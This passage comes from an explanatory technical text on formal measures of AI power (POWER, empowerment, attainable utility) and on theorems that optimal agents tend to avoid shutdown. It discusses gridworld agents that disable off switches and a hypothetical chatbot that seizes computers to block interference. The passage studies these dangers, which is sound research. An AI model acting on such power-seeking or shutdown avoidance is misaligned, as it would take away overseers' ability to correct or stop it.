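This is a good objection to measuring only the final state, but we can answer it by making a fairly small change and counting whole trajectories. The first environment allows two and the second allows four, so their empowerment is 1 bit and 2 bits respectively. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar change, but they still consider POWER a better fit for MDPs because it builds on optimal value.

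Even after this repair, empowerment has the more serious problem that it counts influence nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides which part of an interface responds to a person. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. The robot can activate seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, while blocking every route to a goal. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and open the routes to all four goals. The person can then reach one of the goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or 3.7 bits. A robot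 that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches and block every goal.

POWER does not automatically avoid this mistake. If D gives an independent random reward to each of the 128 possible settings of the switches, a farsighted agent can pick its favourite setting, so the switches will look very valuable. POWER is higher for the useful interface only if D reflects the goals that people might actually have. Its dependence on D is an advantage in this example, provided we know which distribution to use.

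Another option is to list the goals directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, ask how likely a person would be to attain each goal g if they pursued it. They call this probability C(g), possibly discounted for delay, and combine the goals as follows:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

A larger ζ (zeta) gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. In the interface example, this measure is 2 bits when the person can reach all four goals and minus infinity when they can reach none. The probabilities depend on how the person would really act, so the measure can account for human limitations, as the second version of POWER does.

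Empowerment and goal attainment tend to go together in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step choices and compared empowerment with a score that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings every time. Their simulations favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the connection. In environments with a finite list of states, agents that maximize empowerment move to central states from which they can adapt to later reward functions. The result does not carry over straightforwardly to continuous states, where having influence over the future does not always coincide with being well placed to earn rewards.

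### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method for limiting side effects whose baselines we discussed earlier, uses attainable utility to shape an agent's behaviour. Other researchers had suggested limiting side effects by penalizing an agent's empowerment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, objected that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions. They instead gave the agent a modified reward:

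R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)

R is the reward for the agent's main task, and the penalty is the ratio given earlier, the total change in attainable utilities divided by the total attainable utility after doing nothing. λ (lambda) sets how strongly the agent is penalized for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

For example, suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a short route that breaks a vase, for a reward of 1, or by a longer route that changes nothing else, for 0.9. The robot has two auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 if it does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces one of these utilities to 4. The total change is 6 out of 20, so the short route is worth 1 − 0.3λ, and the robot takes the longer route if λ is greater than 1/3. The designer doesn't have to specify that vases matter, but at least one auxiliary goal has to depend on the vase.

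If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In most of the experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty was 1. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

Penalizing resistance to shutdown was harder than penalizing damage to a vase. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step lets the agent run forever instead of shutting down, which changes its value for the auxiliary goal by 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. But if the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing the two actions one step ahead gives a penalty of only 1, before scaling. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent simulate the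 action followed by several steps of doing nothing, and compare the result with doing nothing throughout.

The method was tested in five small gridworlds. In the first three, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling an off switch, respectively. In the fourth, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the test was whether it then put the vase back. In the fifth, it could interfere with a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions.

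| Agent | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with simulation and the stepwise baseline | none |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | crate, person, off switch |
| AUP without simulation | off switch |
| AUP that penalizes only decreases | off switch |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | off switch, pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | vase |
| relative reachability, an earlier method | off switch, vase |

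The agent that penalized only decreases disabled the off switch because this left it better able to pursue the auxiliary goals than shutdown would have. This result supports penalizing gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues were more surprised that the method needed so few auxiliary goals. Five random ones were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate, which suggests that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds.

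These experiments are now mainly of historical interest and do not show that AUP would restrain a capable agent. The method also protects only the agent's own abilities, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out.

### Choosing a measure

POWER is useful when we do not know an agent's goal and want to know, for instance, whether staying switched on would leave it better placed for most of the goals it might have. Empowerment is useful for measuring influence when there is no sensible list of goals, as with a simple organism or a robot that has not yet received a task. When we care about a particular objective, attainable utility is the right measure, and the other two can be misleading. For example, a farsighted agent has more POWER in *wait* than in *candy*, but if the objective assigns 1 to candy, 0.6 to chocolate and 0.3 to a hug, attainable utility is 1 in *candy* and 0.6 in *wait*.

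The weak claim is about the attainable utility of Y, so POWER is relevant to it when we are unsure what Y is. In the three-outcome game, the agent's choice reduced average attainable Y from 3/4 to 1/2, which are also the agent's POWER before and after the choice. For a farsighted agent, then, losing POWER means that anyone who takes over its position can attain less utility, averaged over the objectives in D.

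Other people do not necessarily lose when an agent gains POWER, or gain when it loses POWER. For example, an agent that burns down its own warehouse has fewer options, and so may everyone who stored food there.

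## Proving that most goals favour keeping options open

POWER describes how good a position is for an agent whose goal we don't know. The instrumental convergence thesis is about what such an agent would do, so a proof also needs a way to count the goals for which a given action is best. Turner and colleagues count them with the *optimality probability* of an action. We draw a reward function R from a distribution D and ask how likely it is that some optimal policy for R takes action a in state s:

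P(s, a, γ) = probability that a is optimal at s for a reward function drawn from D

One action is instrumentally convergent compared with another, in this sense, if its optimality probability is higher.

### Counting goals in the waiting game

Suppose the three final outcomes of the waiting game have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 in some order. A very farsighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for the outcome with reward 1.

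| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | candy |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | candy |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | wait |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | wait |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | wait |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | wait |

Waiting is best for four of the six goals, because *wait* leads to two of the three outcomes. This holds for any three different reward values. So if every state has an independent uniform reward, the optimality probability of waiting approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

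A very short-sighted agent compares only the rewards of *candy* and *wait*, so it is equally likely to prefer either. For discount rates in between, we can reuse the comparison from the POWER calculation. Taking the candy earns c, and waiting earns (1 − γ)w + γm, where m is the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards. Since c is uniform, the chance that it lies below a fixed number z is z. The probability that waiting is better is therefore the mean of (1 − γ)w + γm, which is 1/2 + γ/6. This is 58% at γ = 0.5 and 65% at γ = 0.9.

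Turner (2019) proved a general rule of this kind in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the first version of the paper. Suppose every future worth choosing ends in a state where the agent stays forever, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If k of the n possible final states can be reached only by taking one particular action, that action is optimal for a very farsighted agent with probability k/n.

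The rule depends heavily on treating all states alike. Someone who is sure that the agent wants candy will give waiting an optimality probability near 0, and nothing in the rule contradicts that estimate. Turner acknowledged that he could not prove much without treating states alike, since a tailored distribution can make any part of an environment look instrumentally convergent. The 2021 version, by Turner and four co-authors, drops this assumption and counts goals differently.

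### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation φ (phi) reassigns rewards among states. If φ swaps candy and chocolate, then φR gives candy the reward R gave chocolate, and vice versa. The orbit of R contains every reward function we can make from R by reassigning its rewards.

The six goals in the table form an orbit if we shuffle only the rewards of the final outcomes. Shuffling the rewards of all five states gives an orbit of up to 120 goals. A very farsighted agent ignores the rewards of *start* and *wait*, so when all five rewards differ, waiting is best for 80 of the 120 goals.

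Distributions over goals have orbits too. Suppose an observer thinks that candy has a 70% chance of being the best outcome, chocolate 20% and a hug 10%. Waiting then has an optimality probability of 0.3. The three percentages can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, which make up the orbit. The optimality probability of waiting is 0.3 in two of them, 0.8 in two and 0.9 in two, so waiting is more likely than candy to be optimal in four of the six.

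Turner and colleagues define "most" by making this comparison in every orbit. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions:

f ≥most g means that, for every D, at least as many members D′ of D's orbit have f(D′) > g(D′) as have f(D′) < g(D′)

Ties count for neither side. If a reward function gives every state the same reward, its orbit has one member and all actions tie, so it satisfies the definition trivially. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, shuffling the states does not change D, so its orbit also has one member. For the definition to hold, f must then be at least as large as g under D itself.

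Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a claim about every orbit is stronger than a claim about reward functions overall. At γ = 0.5, for example, waiting is optimal for 58% of goals when rewards are drawn uniformly at random. But the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 60 ways, which together form one orbit. Candy is better for 32 of these and waiting for 28, because waiting gives the agent the average of two rewards, one of which may be 0. So in Turner and colleagues' sense of "most", most goals don't favour waiting at γ = 0.5, though they do in the limit as γ approaches 1.

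The definition counts every member of an orbit once, whether or not anybody would give an agent that goal, so it does not measure how often real systems would have such goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much theorems of this kind bear on the risk from AI.

### The proof

In the waiting game, suppose a farsighted agent has a goal for which it prefers the candy. If the rewards of candy and chocolate are swapped, chocolate has the highest reward, so the agent prefers to wait. This swap turns the first two rows of the table into the third and fourth. A second swap would restore the original goals, so different candy goals become different waiting goals, and there must be at least as many waiting goals as candy goals. The last two rows, in which the hug is best, are waiting goals that the swap doesn't produce.

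The general proof works the same way. Let A be the set of futures open to the agent after it takes the smaller option, and B the set open after it takes the larger one. A future here is one of the visit distributions we used to calculate POWER. Suppose a swap φ exchanges some states in pairs, leaves the others alone, and turns every future in A into a future in B. Turner and colleagues then say that B contains a *copy* of A.

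Write best_A(R) for the highest value of any future in A under the reward function R, and suppose that R favours the smaller option, so that best_A(R) > best_B(R). Then:

best_B(φR) ≥ best_A(R) > best_B(R) ≥ best_A(φR)

The first inequality holds because the best future in A has a copy in B. The rewards move with the states, so the copy earns under φR what the original earns under R. The second inequality is the assumption. The third holds because swapping twice restores the original arrangement, so any future in A earns under φR what its copy in B earns under R, which is at most best_B(R).

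So φR favours the larger option whenever R favours the smaller one. Because φ maps different goals to different goals, at least as many members of each orbit favour the larger option as favour the smaller. The same chain of inequalities works for distributions, with average values or probabilities replacing the values for a single goal.

The proof needs only a symmetry in the environment, so it can cover reward functions that nobody has examined, without finding the optimal policy for any of them. It guarantees an even split at worst between goals that favour keeping options open and goals that don't. In the waiting game, the ratio is two to one, because candy can be swapped with the hug as well as with chocolate.

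The argument also gives a limited reason to doubt that simple goals will be safe. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If a simple goal favours the smaller option, we can describe one that favours the larger by adding an instruction to swap the states. If that instruction takes c bits, the goals that favour the larger option have at least 2^−c times the total probability of those that favour the smaller. Their probability therefore can't be zero, but the guarantee is weak. For c = 15 the factor is about 1 in 33,000, and describing the swap may take many more bits in a complicated environment.

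### The theorems of 2021

Turner and colleagues proved several versions of this result, for POWER and for optimality probability, which differ in the futures they compare. F(s) is the set of futures available from state s. Some of these futures are never strictly better than all the others, whatever the goal, so the agent can do just as well without them. Removing them leaves F_nd(s), the set of non-dominated futures.

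Proposition 6.6 is about the POWER of states:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

It requires bounded rewards, so that the averages exist. In the earlier example, the left-hand state's futures contain a copy of the terminal state's, and the right-hand state's futures contain a copy of the left-hand state's, so POWER tends to increase from the terminal state to the left-hand state to the right-hand state.

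Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. Let F_a be the futures in which the agent takes a at s, and F_a′ those in which it takes a′. If F_a contains a copy of F_a′, two conclusions follow for every discount rate, each with its own condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then the expected POWER after a is ≥most the expected POWER after a′.
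- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions, or others with identical effects, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

The second condition concerns other routes to the same outcome. Suppose a leads to chocolate and a′ leads to candy after the same delay, but a third action reaches the chocolate sooner. Every farsighted agent that wants chocolate takes the third action, so a is never best, even though the futures available after a contain a copy of those available after a′.

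Having a copy at every discount rate is a strict requirement because the timing has to match as well as the destinations. The waiting game doesn't meet it, because an agent that takes the candy reaches its final state at the next step, whereas an agent that waits always arrives one step later. No swap of states can remove that delay, which is why the orbit could favour candy at γ = 0.5.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering only agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, so delays of a few steps have no effect. It replaces whole futures with long-run patterns, which list the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. Heading for chocolate produces a pattern with 100% in *chocolate*, and endlessly alternating between two states produces one with 50% in each.

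Let K and K′ be two sets of long-run patterns available from s. The theorem has two conditions. K must contain a copy of K′, and the patterns in K and K′ must not share any state with the remaining non-dominated patterns. Then:

P(the best pattern is in K) ≥most P(the best pattern is in K′)

In the waiting game, K consists of ending in *chocolate* and ending in *hug*, and K′ consists of ending in *candy*. The agent can't stay in *start* or *wait*, so no other patterns exist and both conditions hold.

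Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, and the agent can reach either of them with certainty, then:

P(the best pattern is something other than staying in x) ≥most P(the best pattern is staying in x)

The swap exchanges x with the other state. If the agent can stay in a third state, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions. The other results have similar clauses for cases where the larger option offers something worthwhile beyond the copy.

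### Ghosts, shutdown and a vase

Turner and colleagues open with a small environment in which the agent can go to either the left-hand or the right-hand state from the earlier example. On the right, but not on the left, it can also stay in the neighbouring state. Swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns every left-hand future into a right-hand one with the same timing, so by proposition 6.9 most goals favour going right at every discount rate. If we compare only these two sides, with uniformly distributed rewards and a very farsighted agent, going right is better for about 60% of goals.

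Pac-Man is a larger example. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the game but not its score, so a goal can assign any reward to any screen, and most goals have nothing to do with eating dots. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays on its final screen forever. If a ghost is just to his left, going left leads to one particular final screen, while going right leaves many other endings reachable. By corollary 6.14, agents that maximize average reward tend not to go left.

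This requires that the player can guarantee at least one other ending. If the ghosts move at random, the player may have only a gamble between endings, and no swap can turn one certain ending into a gamble. Suppose dying leads to one ending, surviving leads to either of two others with equal chances, and the three endings have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 in some order. Dying is better when its reward is 1 or 0.9, which is the case in four of the six possible orders. A player who can steer towards many endings may still usually do better by surviving, but the corollary doesn't prove it.

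Shutdown works like Pac-Man's death if the model represents it as one terminal state. By the corollary, agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in other states, so they tend never to enter shutdown, because they could not leave it. With independent, identically distributed rewards and 100 possible endings, shutdown is the best ending for 1% of goals. That figure depends on how the modeller divided the world into states, because it counts shutdown as one state out of 100.

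Ordinary states are different because an agent can pass through them without staying. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to end up idling there, but it may well cross that spot on its way elsewhere.

They also apply their results to a robot in a room with a vase. Suppose the robot can take either of two routes that take equally long, one of which knocks over the vase, and it can't repair the vase or return to its starting point. If it leaves the vase intact now, it can still break it later. Swapping "intact" and "broken" in the descriptions of all later states turns each future that begins with breaking the vase into one that begins with leaving it intact. So by proposition 6.9, most goals favour leaving the vase alone for now. But with independent uniform rewards, a farsighted robot's best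 final state is as likely to have a broken vase as an intact one, so for half of all goals the robot eventually breaks the vase.

### When more POWER is a detour

It is not true by definition that optimal policies tend to seek POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's follow-up post of December 2019, presents it as a story about education. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to one of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. They can go to college after trade school, but not to trade school after college.

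To keep the model small, let the third career be staying at the trade school. Trade school then leaves all three careers open, while college leaves two. With uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college 2/3. Yet trade school is the optimal first move for only one third of goals, those that give its career the highest reward. For the other two thirds, going straight to college is optimal because the detour through trade school would delay the best career.

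POWER and optimality probability disagree because POWER depends on how much each goal gains, whereas optimality probability depends only on how many goals gain. At γ = 0.99, goals that give the third career the highest reward gain about 25 units on average from choosing trade school first, because they receive the better career's reward at every later step. The remaining goals lose about 0.4 units on average because trade school delays their reward by one step. The mean change in reward is therefore well above zero, but the median is below zero.

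Theorem 6.13 gives the right answer here because it counts the endings reachable from the agent's current state. The college route leads to two endings, and the trade school has one of its own. The trade school also offers a slower way to the two college endings, which raises its POWER but adds no new endings. An agent placed at random in one of the schools before learning its goal would do better at the trade school, but an agent that already knows its goal and is choosing where to go usually would not.

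### The correction of 2019

The first version of the paper included a similar environment, with a note that agents don't always move towards the state with the most POWER. But Turner drew much bolder conclusions from its last theorem. He wrote that optimal farsighted agents would usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation, and that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world would be malign.

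The theorem was about the *contribution* that a set of futures makes to the POWER of the current state. This is the value those futures achieve, weighted by probability and summed over only the goals for which they are optimal. Turner proved that a set that contributes much more than another is also more likely to contain the optimal future. With uniform rewards, a set that contributes 100 times as much is at least 50 times as likely to contain it.

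AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the problem with this interpretation. In the waiting game with a farsighted agent, waiting is optimal for 2/3 of goals and earns 3/4 on average when it is, so it contributes 1/2. Candy is optimal for 1/3 of goals and also earns 3/4 on average, so it contributes 1/4. Waiting contributes twice as much because it is optimal twice as often. Since we had to know how often each action is optimal to calculate its contribution, we couldn't use the theorem to predict which action to expect. The theorem also wasn't about the POWER of *wait* and *candy* themselves, which is 2/3 and 1/2 respectively.

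Turner accepted the criticism in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called the relationship "a bit tautological" and said he would soften his earlier claims. He knew of no errors in the proofs, and the results about farsighted agents and final states still stood. But Shah's story of the two schools was a counterexample to the simple theorem Turner had hoped for, that agents seek out the future states with the most power. Shah became a co-author of the 2021 paper. It gives conditions under which optimal policies tend to seek power, and cautions that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will do so.

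### Comparing in pairs and spending power

The 2021 theorems compare options two at a time, and an option can win every such comparison without being optimal for most goals. Suppose an agent can take a path to a fork with two endings, or one of eight paths that each lead to a single ending. If the agent is farsighted and rewards are independent and uniform, the fork is optimal with probability 0.2 and each of the other paths with probability 0.1, so one of those eight paths is optimal for four goals in five.

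The theorems also do not imply that an agent keeps gaining POWER, or even keeps what it has. In the waiting game, even a farsighted agent that waits gives up some POWER, and it gives up more when it takes the chocolate. Similarly, people usually save money to spend it eventually.

A one-way street with four places in a row shows this more clearly. At each of the first three places, the agent can stay or move to the next one. It can never go back, so at the last place it can only stay. The figures below are for independent uniform rewards and a very farsighted agent.

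| Where the agent is | POWER if it stays | POWER if it moves on | Share of goals for which moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| first place | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| second place | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| third place | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying at the first place preserves the most POWER, because all four endings remain available. But an agent that stays for good gets only one of them, and for three quarters of goals, one of the three endings further on is better. By theorem 6.13, moving on is therefore optimal for more goals than staying. Corollary 6.14 still applies if the last place represents shutdown. Starting from the first place, the agent stops before the last place for three quarters of goals, even though for most goals it first loses some POWER by moving on.

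## Checking how the result depends on the way states are described

The theorems compare options by matching the futures that each makes available, and a future is made up of states. A modeller therefore has to decide what counts as a separate state before applying the theorems, and that decision can reverse the result of the comparison.

### Splitting and merging states

In the waiting game, waiting is best for two thirds of a farsighted agent's possible goals because it leads to two of the three endings. Suppose the candy comes in eight wrappers, the agent can pick one, and we treat each wrapper as a separate ending with its own reward. Waiting now leads to two of the ten endings, so it is best for only a fifth of goals. The figures below assume independent uniform rewards.

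| How the modeller describes the endings | Share of goals for which waiting is best |
|---|---|
| candy, chocolate, hug | 2/3 |
| candy in eight wrappers, and the agent picks one | 1/5 |
| candy in very many wrappers, and chance picks one | about 3/4 |
| candy, and "something other than candy" | 1/2 |

When chance picks the wrapper, the agent's expected reward is the average of the wrappers' rewards, which is close to 1/2 if there are many wrappers. Waiting is then better unless chocolate and the hug are both worth less than 1/2, which is true of a quarter of goals. So splitting a state makes it optimal for more goals only if the agent can choose among the pieces.

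Commenters on Turner's posts made the same point about Pac-Man. If the model contained five googolplex versions of "game over", and the player could reach any of them by running into the nearest ghost, dying at once would be optimal for most goals. Turner agreed that this would follow. Another commenter merged states instead, treating everything that can happen to a surviving player as a single final state. Dying and surviving then lead to one ending each, and the tendency to survive disappears.

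Turner and colleagues' result for Pac-Man also depends on their assumption that the game stays on its final screen after a death. If every death instead led to the same blank screen, and the player was bound to die eventually, all policies would end in the same state. An agent that maximizes average reward would then have no preference between dying now and dying later.

Turner replied that a modeller can't divide up states at will, because the state graph is fixed by the environment, which determines what happens, and the agent's design, which determines what it can observe and do. Anyone who posits five googolplex versions of "game over" is therefore making a factual claim about a particular system, and Turner considered it false. We can also check such a claim without running the agent. This addressed a commenter's worry that we would learn about dangerous agents too late if we had to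 watch what optimal agents do to find the right model.

The commenter objected that this only moves the choice to the agent's design, since engineers can encode the same problem in many ways. But he expected practical needs to narrow the choice, because the agent performs badly with too few states and the model becomes unwieldy with too many. He thought the workable models in between would mostly give the same results about power-seeking. Turner did not insist on a single correct encoding either. He said that to predict what future agents will do, we have to combine our beliefs about the environment, how people will design the agents, and which goals agents of each design will have.

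The encoding seems to settle the matter for a system that already exists, but we don't know the encoding of a system nobody has built. Even a known encoding can give a strange answer. Suppose that a losing player in a game types three initials onto the final screen, while a winner sees a single closing picture. An agent that observes the screen has 26³ = 17,576 possible endings if it loses and one if it wins, so nearly all ways of assigning rewards to screens favour losing. The count is correct, but hardly anyone would give an agent a goal that depends on the initials.

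One remedy is to count only the differences between states that are likely to affect the reward. Turner explored this later by letting the reward depend on a few features of each state. If the reward depends on whether the agent gets candy or chocolate but not on the wrapper, the eight wrappers count as one, and waiting is again best for two thirds of goals. However, the choice of features can destroy the symmetry that the proof needs. In one of Turner's examples, going left ends at coordinates (−1, −1), going right ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that.

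### Adding a log of the agent's actions

Suppose the agent in the waiting game has two buttons. At *start*, the left button takes the candy and the right button waits. At *wait*, the left button leads to chocolate and the right button to a hug. Once the agent has the candy, the buttons do nothing. Now we add a log of every button press to the state. The log doesn't affect anything else.

| Buttons pressed | Ending without the log | Ending with the log |
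|---|---|---|
| left, left | candy | candy, "left, left" |
| left, right | candy | candy, "left, right" |
| right, left | chocolate | chocolate, "right, left" |
| right, right | hug | hug, "right, right" |

With the log there are four endings, two on each side, so waiting is best for only half of goals. Playing for longer doesn't change that fraction, because each further press doubles the number of endings on both sides. The log turns the state graph into a tree that branches equally everywhere. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, any two states with the same number of moves left have the same POWER, so no action leads to more POWER than the alternatives.

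The commenter who raised this thought it showed a defect in the theory, because a record that influences nothing should not remove an agent's reasons to stay alive. He also argued that such records are common, because a state contains an implicit log whenever we could work out from it everything the agent has done. We could do this in any deterministic world where the present also determines the past, unless two actions have exactly the same effect.

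Turner replied that an ordinary record, such as security camera footage, is different from the log. A blown-up robot can no longer influence the footage, but the log would go on recording its choices. The commenter then asked him to imagine a robot that is shut in a box but still makes choices, which the state somehow registers. This is a fair reply, because such a robot does keep as many futures as a free one, though those futures differ from one another only in ways that few people would care about.

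Turner accepted that most goals over the enlarged set of states do not favour any particular action. The original goals remain in the enlarged model as the goals that ignore the log, and two thirds of them still favour waiting, but they are now a tiny minority. The rest depend on the log, and such goals can reward any behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches is behaving optimally for a goal that gives 1 if the log shows exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise.

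The result depends heavily on what the history contains. In an example adapted from Turner, an agent sees a picture of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of ten steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, the picture freezes and its later actions have no effect. If it flips the second pixel first instead, it keeps control. Suppose each item a goal can distinguish has an independent random value.

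| What the goal evaluates | Possibilities after freezing | Possibilities after keeping control | Share of goals that favour freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final picture | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| the whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 4⁹ = 262,144 | about 1 in 262,000 |
| the pictures and the agent's actions | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1/2 |

Defining goals over whole histories strengthens instrumental convergence if the histories contain only the agent's observations, but removes it if they also contain the agent's actions. An agent that can no longer change what it observes can still choose which buttons to press, and that choice affects how well it achieves a goal that depends on button presses.

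Turner's main defence was that the goals people actually specify are much more structured than random preferences over logs. A typical reward function adds up rewards for the state of the world, regardless of which actions led to it. His critic largely agreed, and suggested weighting each goal by how likely we are to meet a system that pursues it, with more weight on goals that have short descriptions. The critic's example was a sales chatbot that tries to maximize what a customer pays. Even if its possible outputs form a perfectly even tree, its best policy might be to write messages that take over computers and stop anyone from interfering with the payments. Turner replied that this example concerns only one goal, while convergence is a claim about most goals.

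Assuming that goals have short descriptions is not enough to expect convergence because, as Turner pointed out, many simple goals depend on the log, such as a reward for pressing the left button ten times in a row. A better reason to expect convergence is that people rarely care which buttons a machine has pressed. This assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorems.

### Dreamland

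Thorstad uses a similar construction to argue that the theorems do not identify a lasting danger. He starts with an environment in which an agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave the network. If the agent can also stay in the same state, a large enough Dreamland contains a copy of every future available in either room. By proposition 6.9, most goals then favour entering Dreamland over entering either room, at every discount rate.

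For example, suppose the rooms contain a total of three final states and shutdown is a single state. With independent, identically distributed rewards, a farsighted agent shuts down for a quarter of goals. If the alternative to the rooms is instead Dreamland, with 97 final states, the agent enters it for 97% of goals. Thorstad suggests that the dream states could stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

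He presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then teaching agents about Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If they say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the dream states about equally, they give up the kind of argument that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown. A large network of states would then be worth little more than a single state, so it would hardly matter that the model represents shutdown as a single state.

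A defender can accept that the first conclusion is mathematically correct but deny that the remedy is easy. The 97% includes all the goals that give a different reward to each way of counting sheep. A robot that wants to fetch coffee gets no coffee in any dream state, so a bigger Dreamland is no more attractive to it than a small one. For the remedy to work, its designers would have to make it care about what happens in Dreamland. If they had that much control over its goals, they could make it willing to shut down instead.

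The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer, and Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the view that an agent would value the dream states alike. A defender can group the states that are treated alike by the goals an agent is likely to have, then count the groups. But the conclusion then depends on an assumption about goals as well as on the structure of the environment, which is roughly Thorstad's point.

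Another answer is to compare power without counting outcomes. On one of Tarsney's definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. The agent with more power can always do what it would have done with less, so it can never be worse off by the standards of its own goal. Splitting an outcome into a million versions doesn't change this, provided the more powerful agent can still bring about each version. Tarsney applies this definition to survival. A destroyed agent has no further effect on the world, and a surviving agent could, with some idealization, achieve the same result by doing nothing.

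This argument still depends partly on how we describe outcomes. If the description distinguishes an agent that someone switched off from one that stood idle, standing idle no longer produces the same outcome as shutdown. The argument doesn't apply to Thorstad's environment either, because an agent that enters a room can't go to Dreamland later. It would apply if the door to Dreamland stayed open and the delay made no difference. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely, if ever, meet his condition, since most involve trade-offs. He also considers a broader definition that allows us to relabel outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. This definition ranks more situations, but it brings back the problem of deciding which outcomes count as separate.

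### Goals that ignore the vase

In the example of the robot and the vase, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid "immediately" breaking the vase. An earlier draft lacked that word, and a commenter objected that an agent has no reason to spare a vase it doesn't care about. He added that swapping "intact" and "broken" turns every goal of preserving the vase into a goal of breaking it. He thought most goals either favor a broken vase or don't depend on its condition. Turner replied that he had meant only the robot's next move.

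That reply is correct for the model, but it doesn't remove the problem of indifference. The modeller lists every combination of the robot's position and the vase's condition as a separate state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the probability that a goal ignores the vase is zero, but it may be close to one among the goals people would give a delivery robot. The definition of "most" counts an indifferent goal as a tie, so the theorem can hold even if every goal anyone uses is indifferent.

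Ties also break easily. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step once it has arrived, plus a small bonus ε for every step the vase is intact. If the careful route takes one step longer, the robot spares the vase only when ε is greater than 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Without the bonus, it always takes the short route. The tie holds in the original example because both routes are equally long.

The vase example also shows that the same theorems can be presented as good news. As another commenter observed, agents that keep their options open should avoid irreversible changes. This is not very reassuring, though, because some goals are indifferent to such changes.

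### Wentworth's review

The alignment researcher John Wentworth praised Turner's 2019 post for proposing a basically correct notion of power, but thought MDPs were the wrong setting for explaining where convergence comes from. An MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state, so moving a cup and destroying a city are both transitions between states. It has no built-in way to represent that an action changed a small part of the world, that two agents want the same resource, or that an agent controls one thing and cares about another. We can find that a state has high POWER without learning which of its features are responsible.

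Wentworth proposed representing the world as a network of interacting variables, some of which an agent controls. He illustrated the idea with a strategy game in which players build, move and destroy many units and buildings. In the long run, the exact arrangement of these hardly matters, because players can change it if they have the resources. A player's options much later in the game depend mainly on a few resource counts, so players with very different long-term plans will compete for the same resources.

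More generally, let X be all the variables near an agent and Z something far away in space or time. Wentworth's conjecture is that Z usually depends on X only through a small summary, f(X), such as the amount of money in a treasury:

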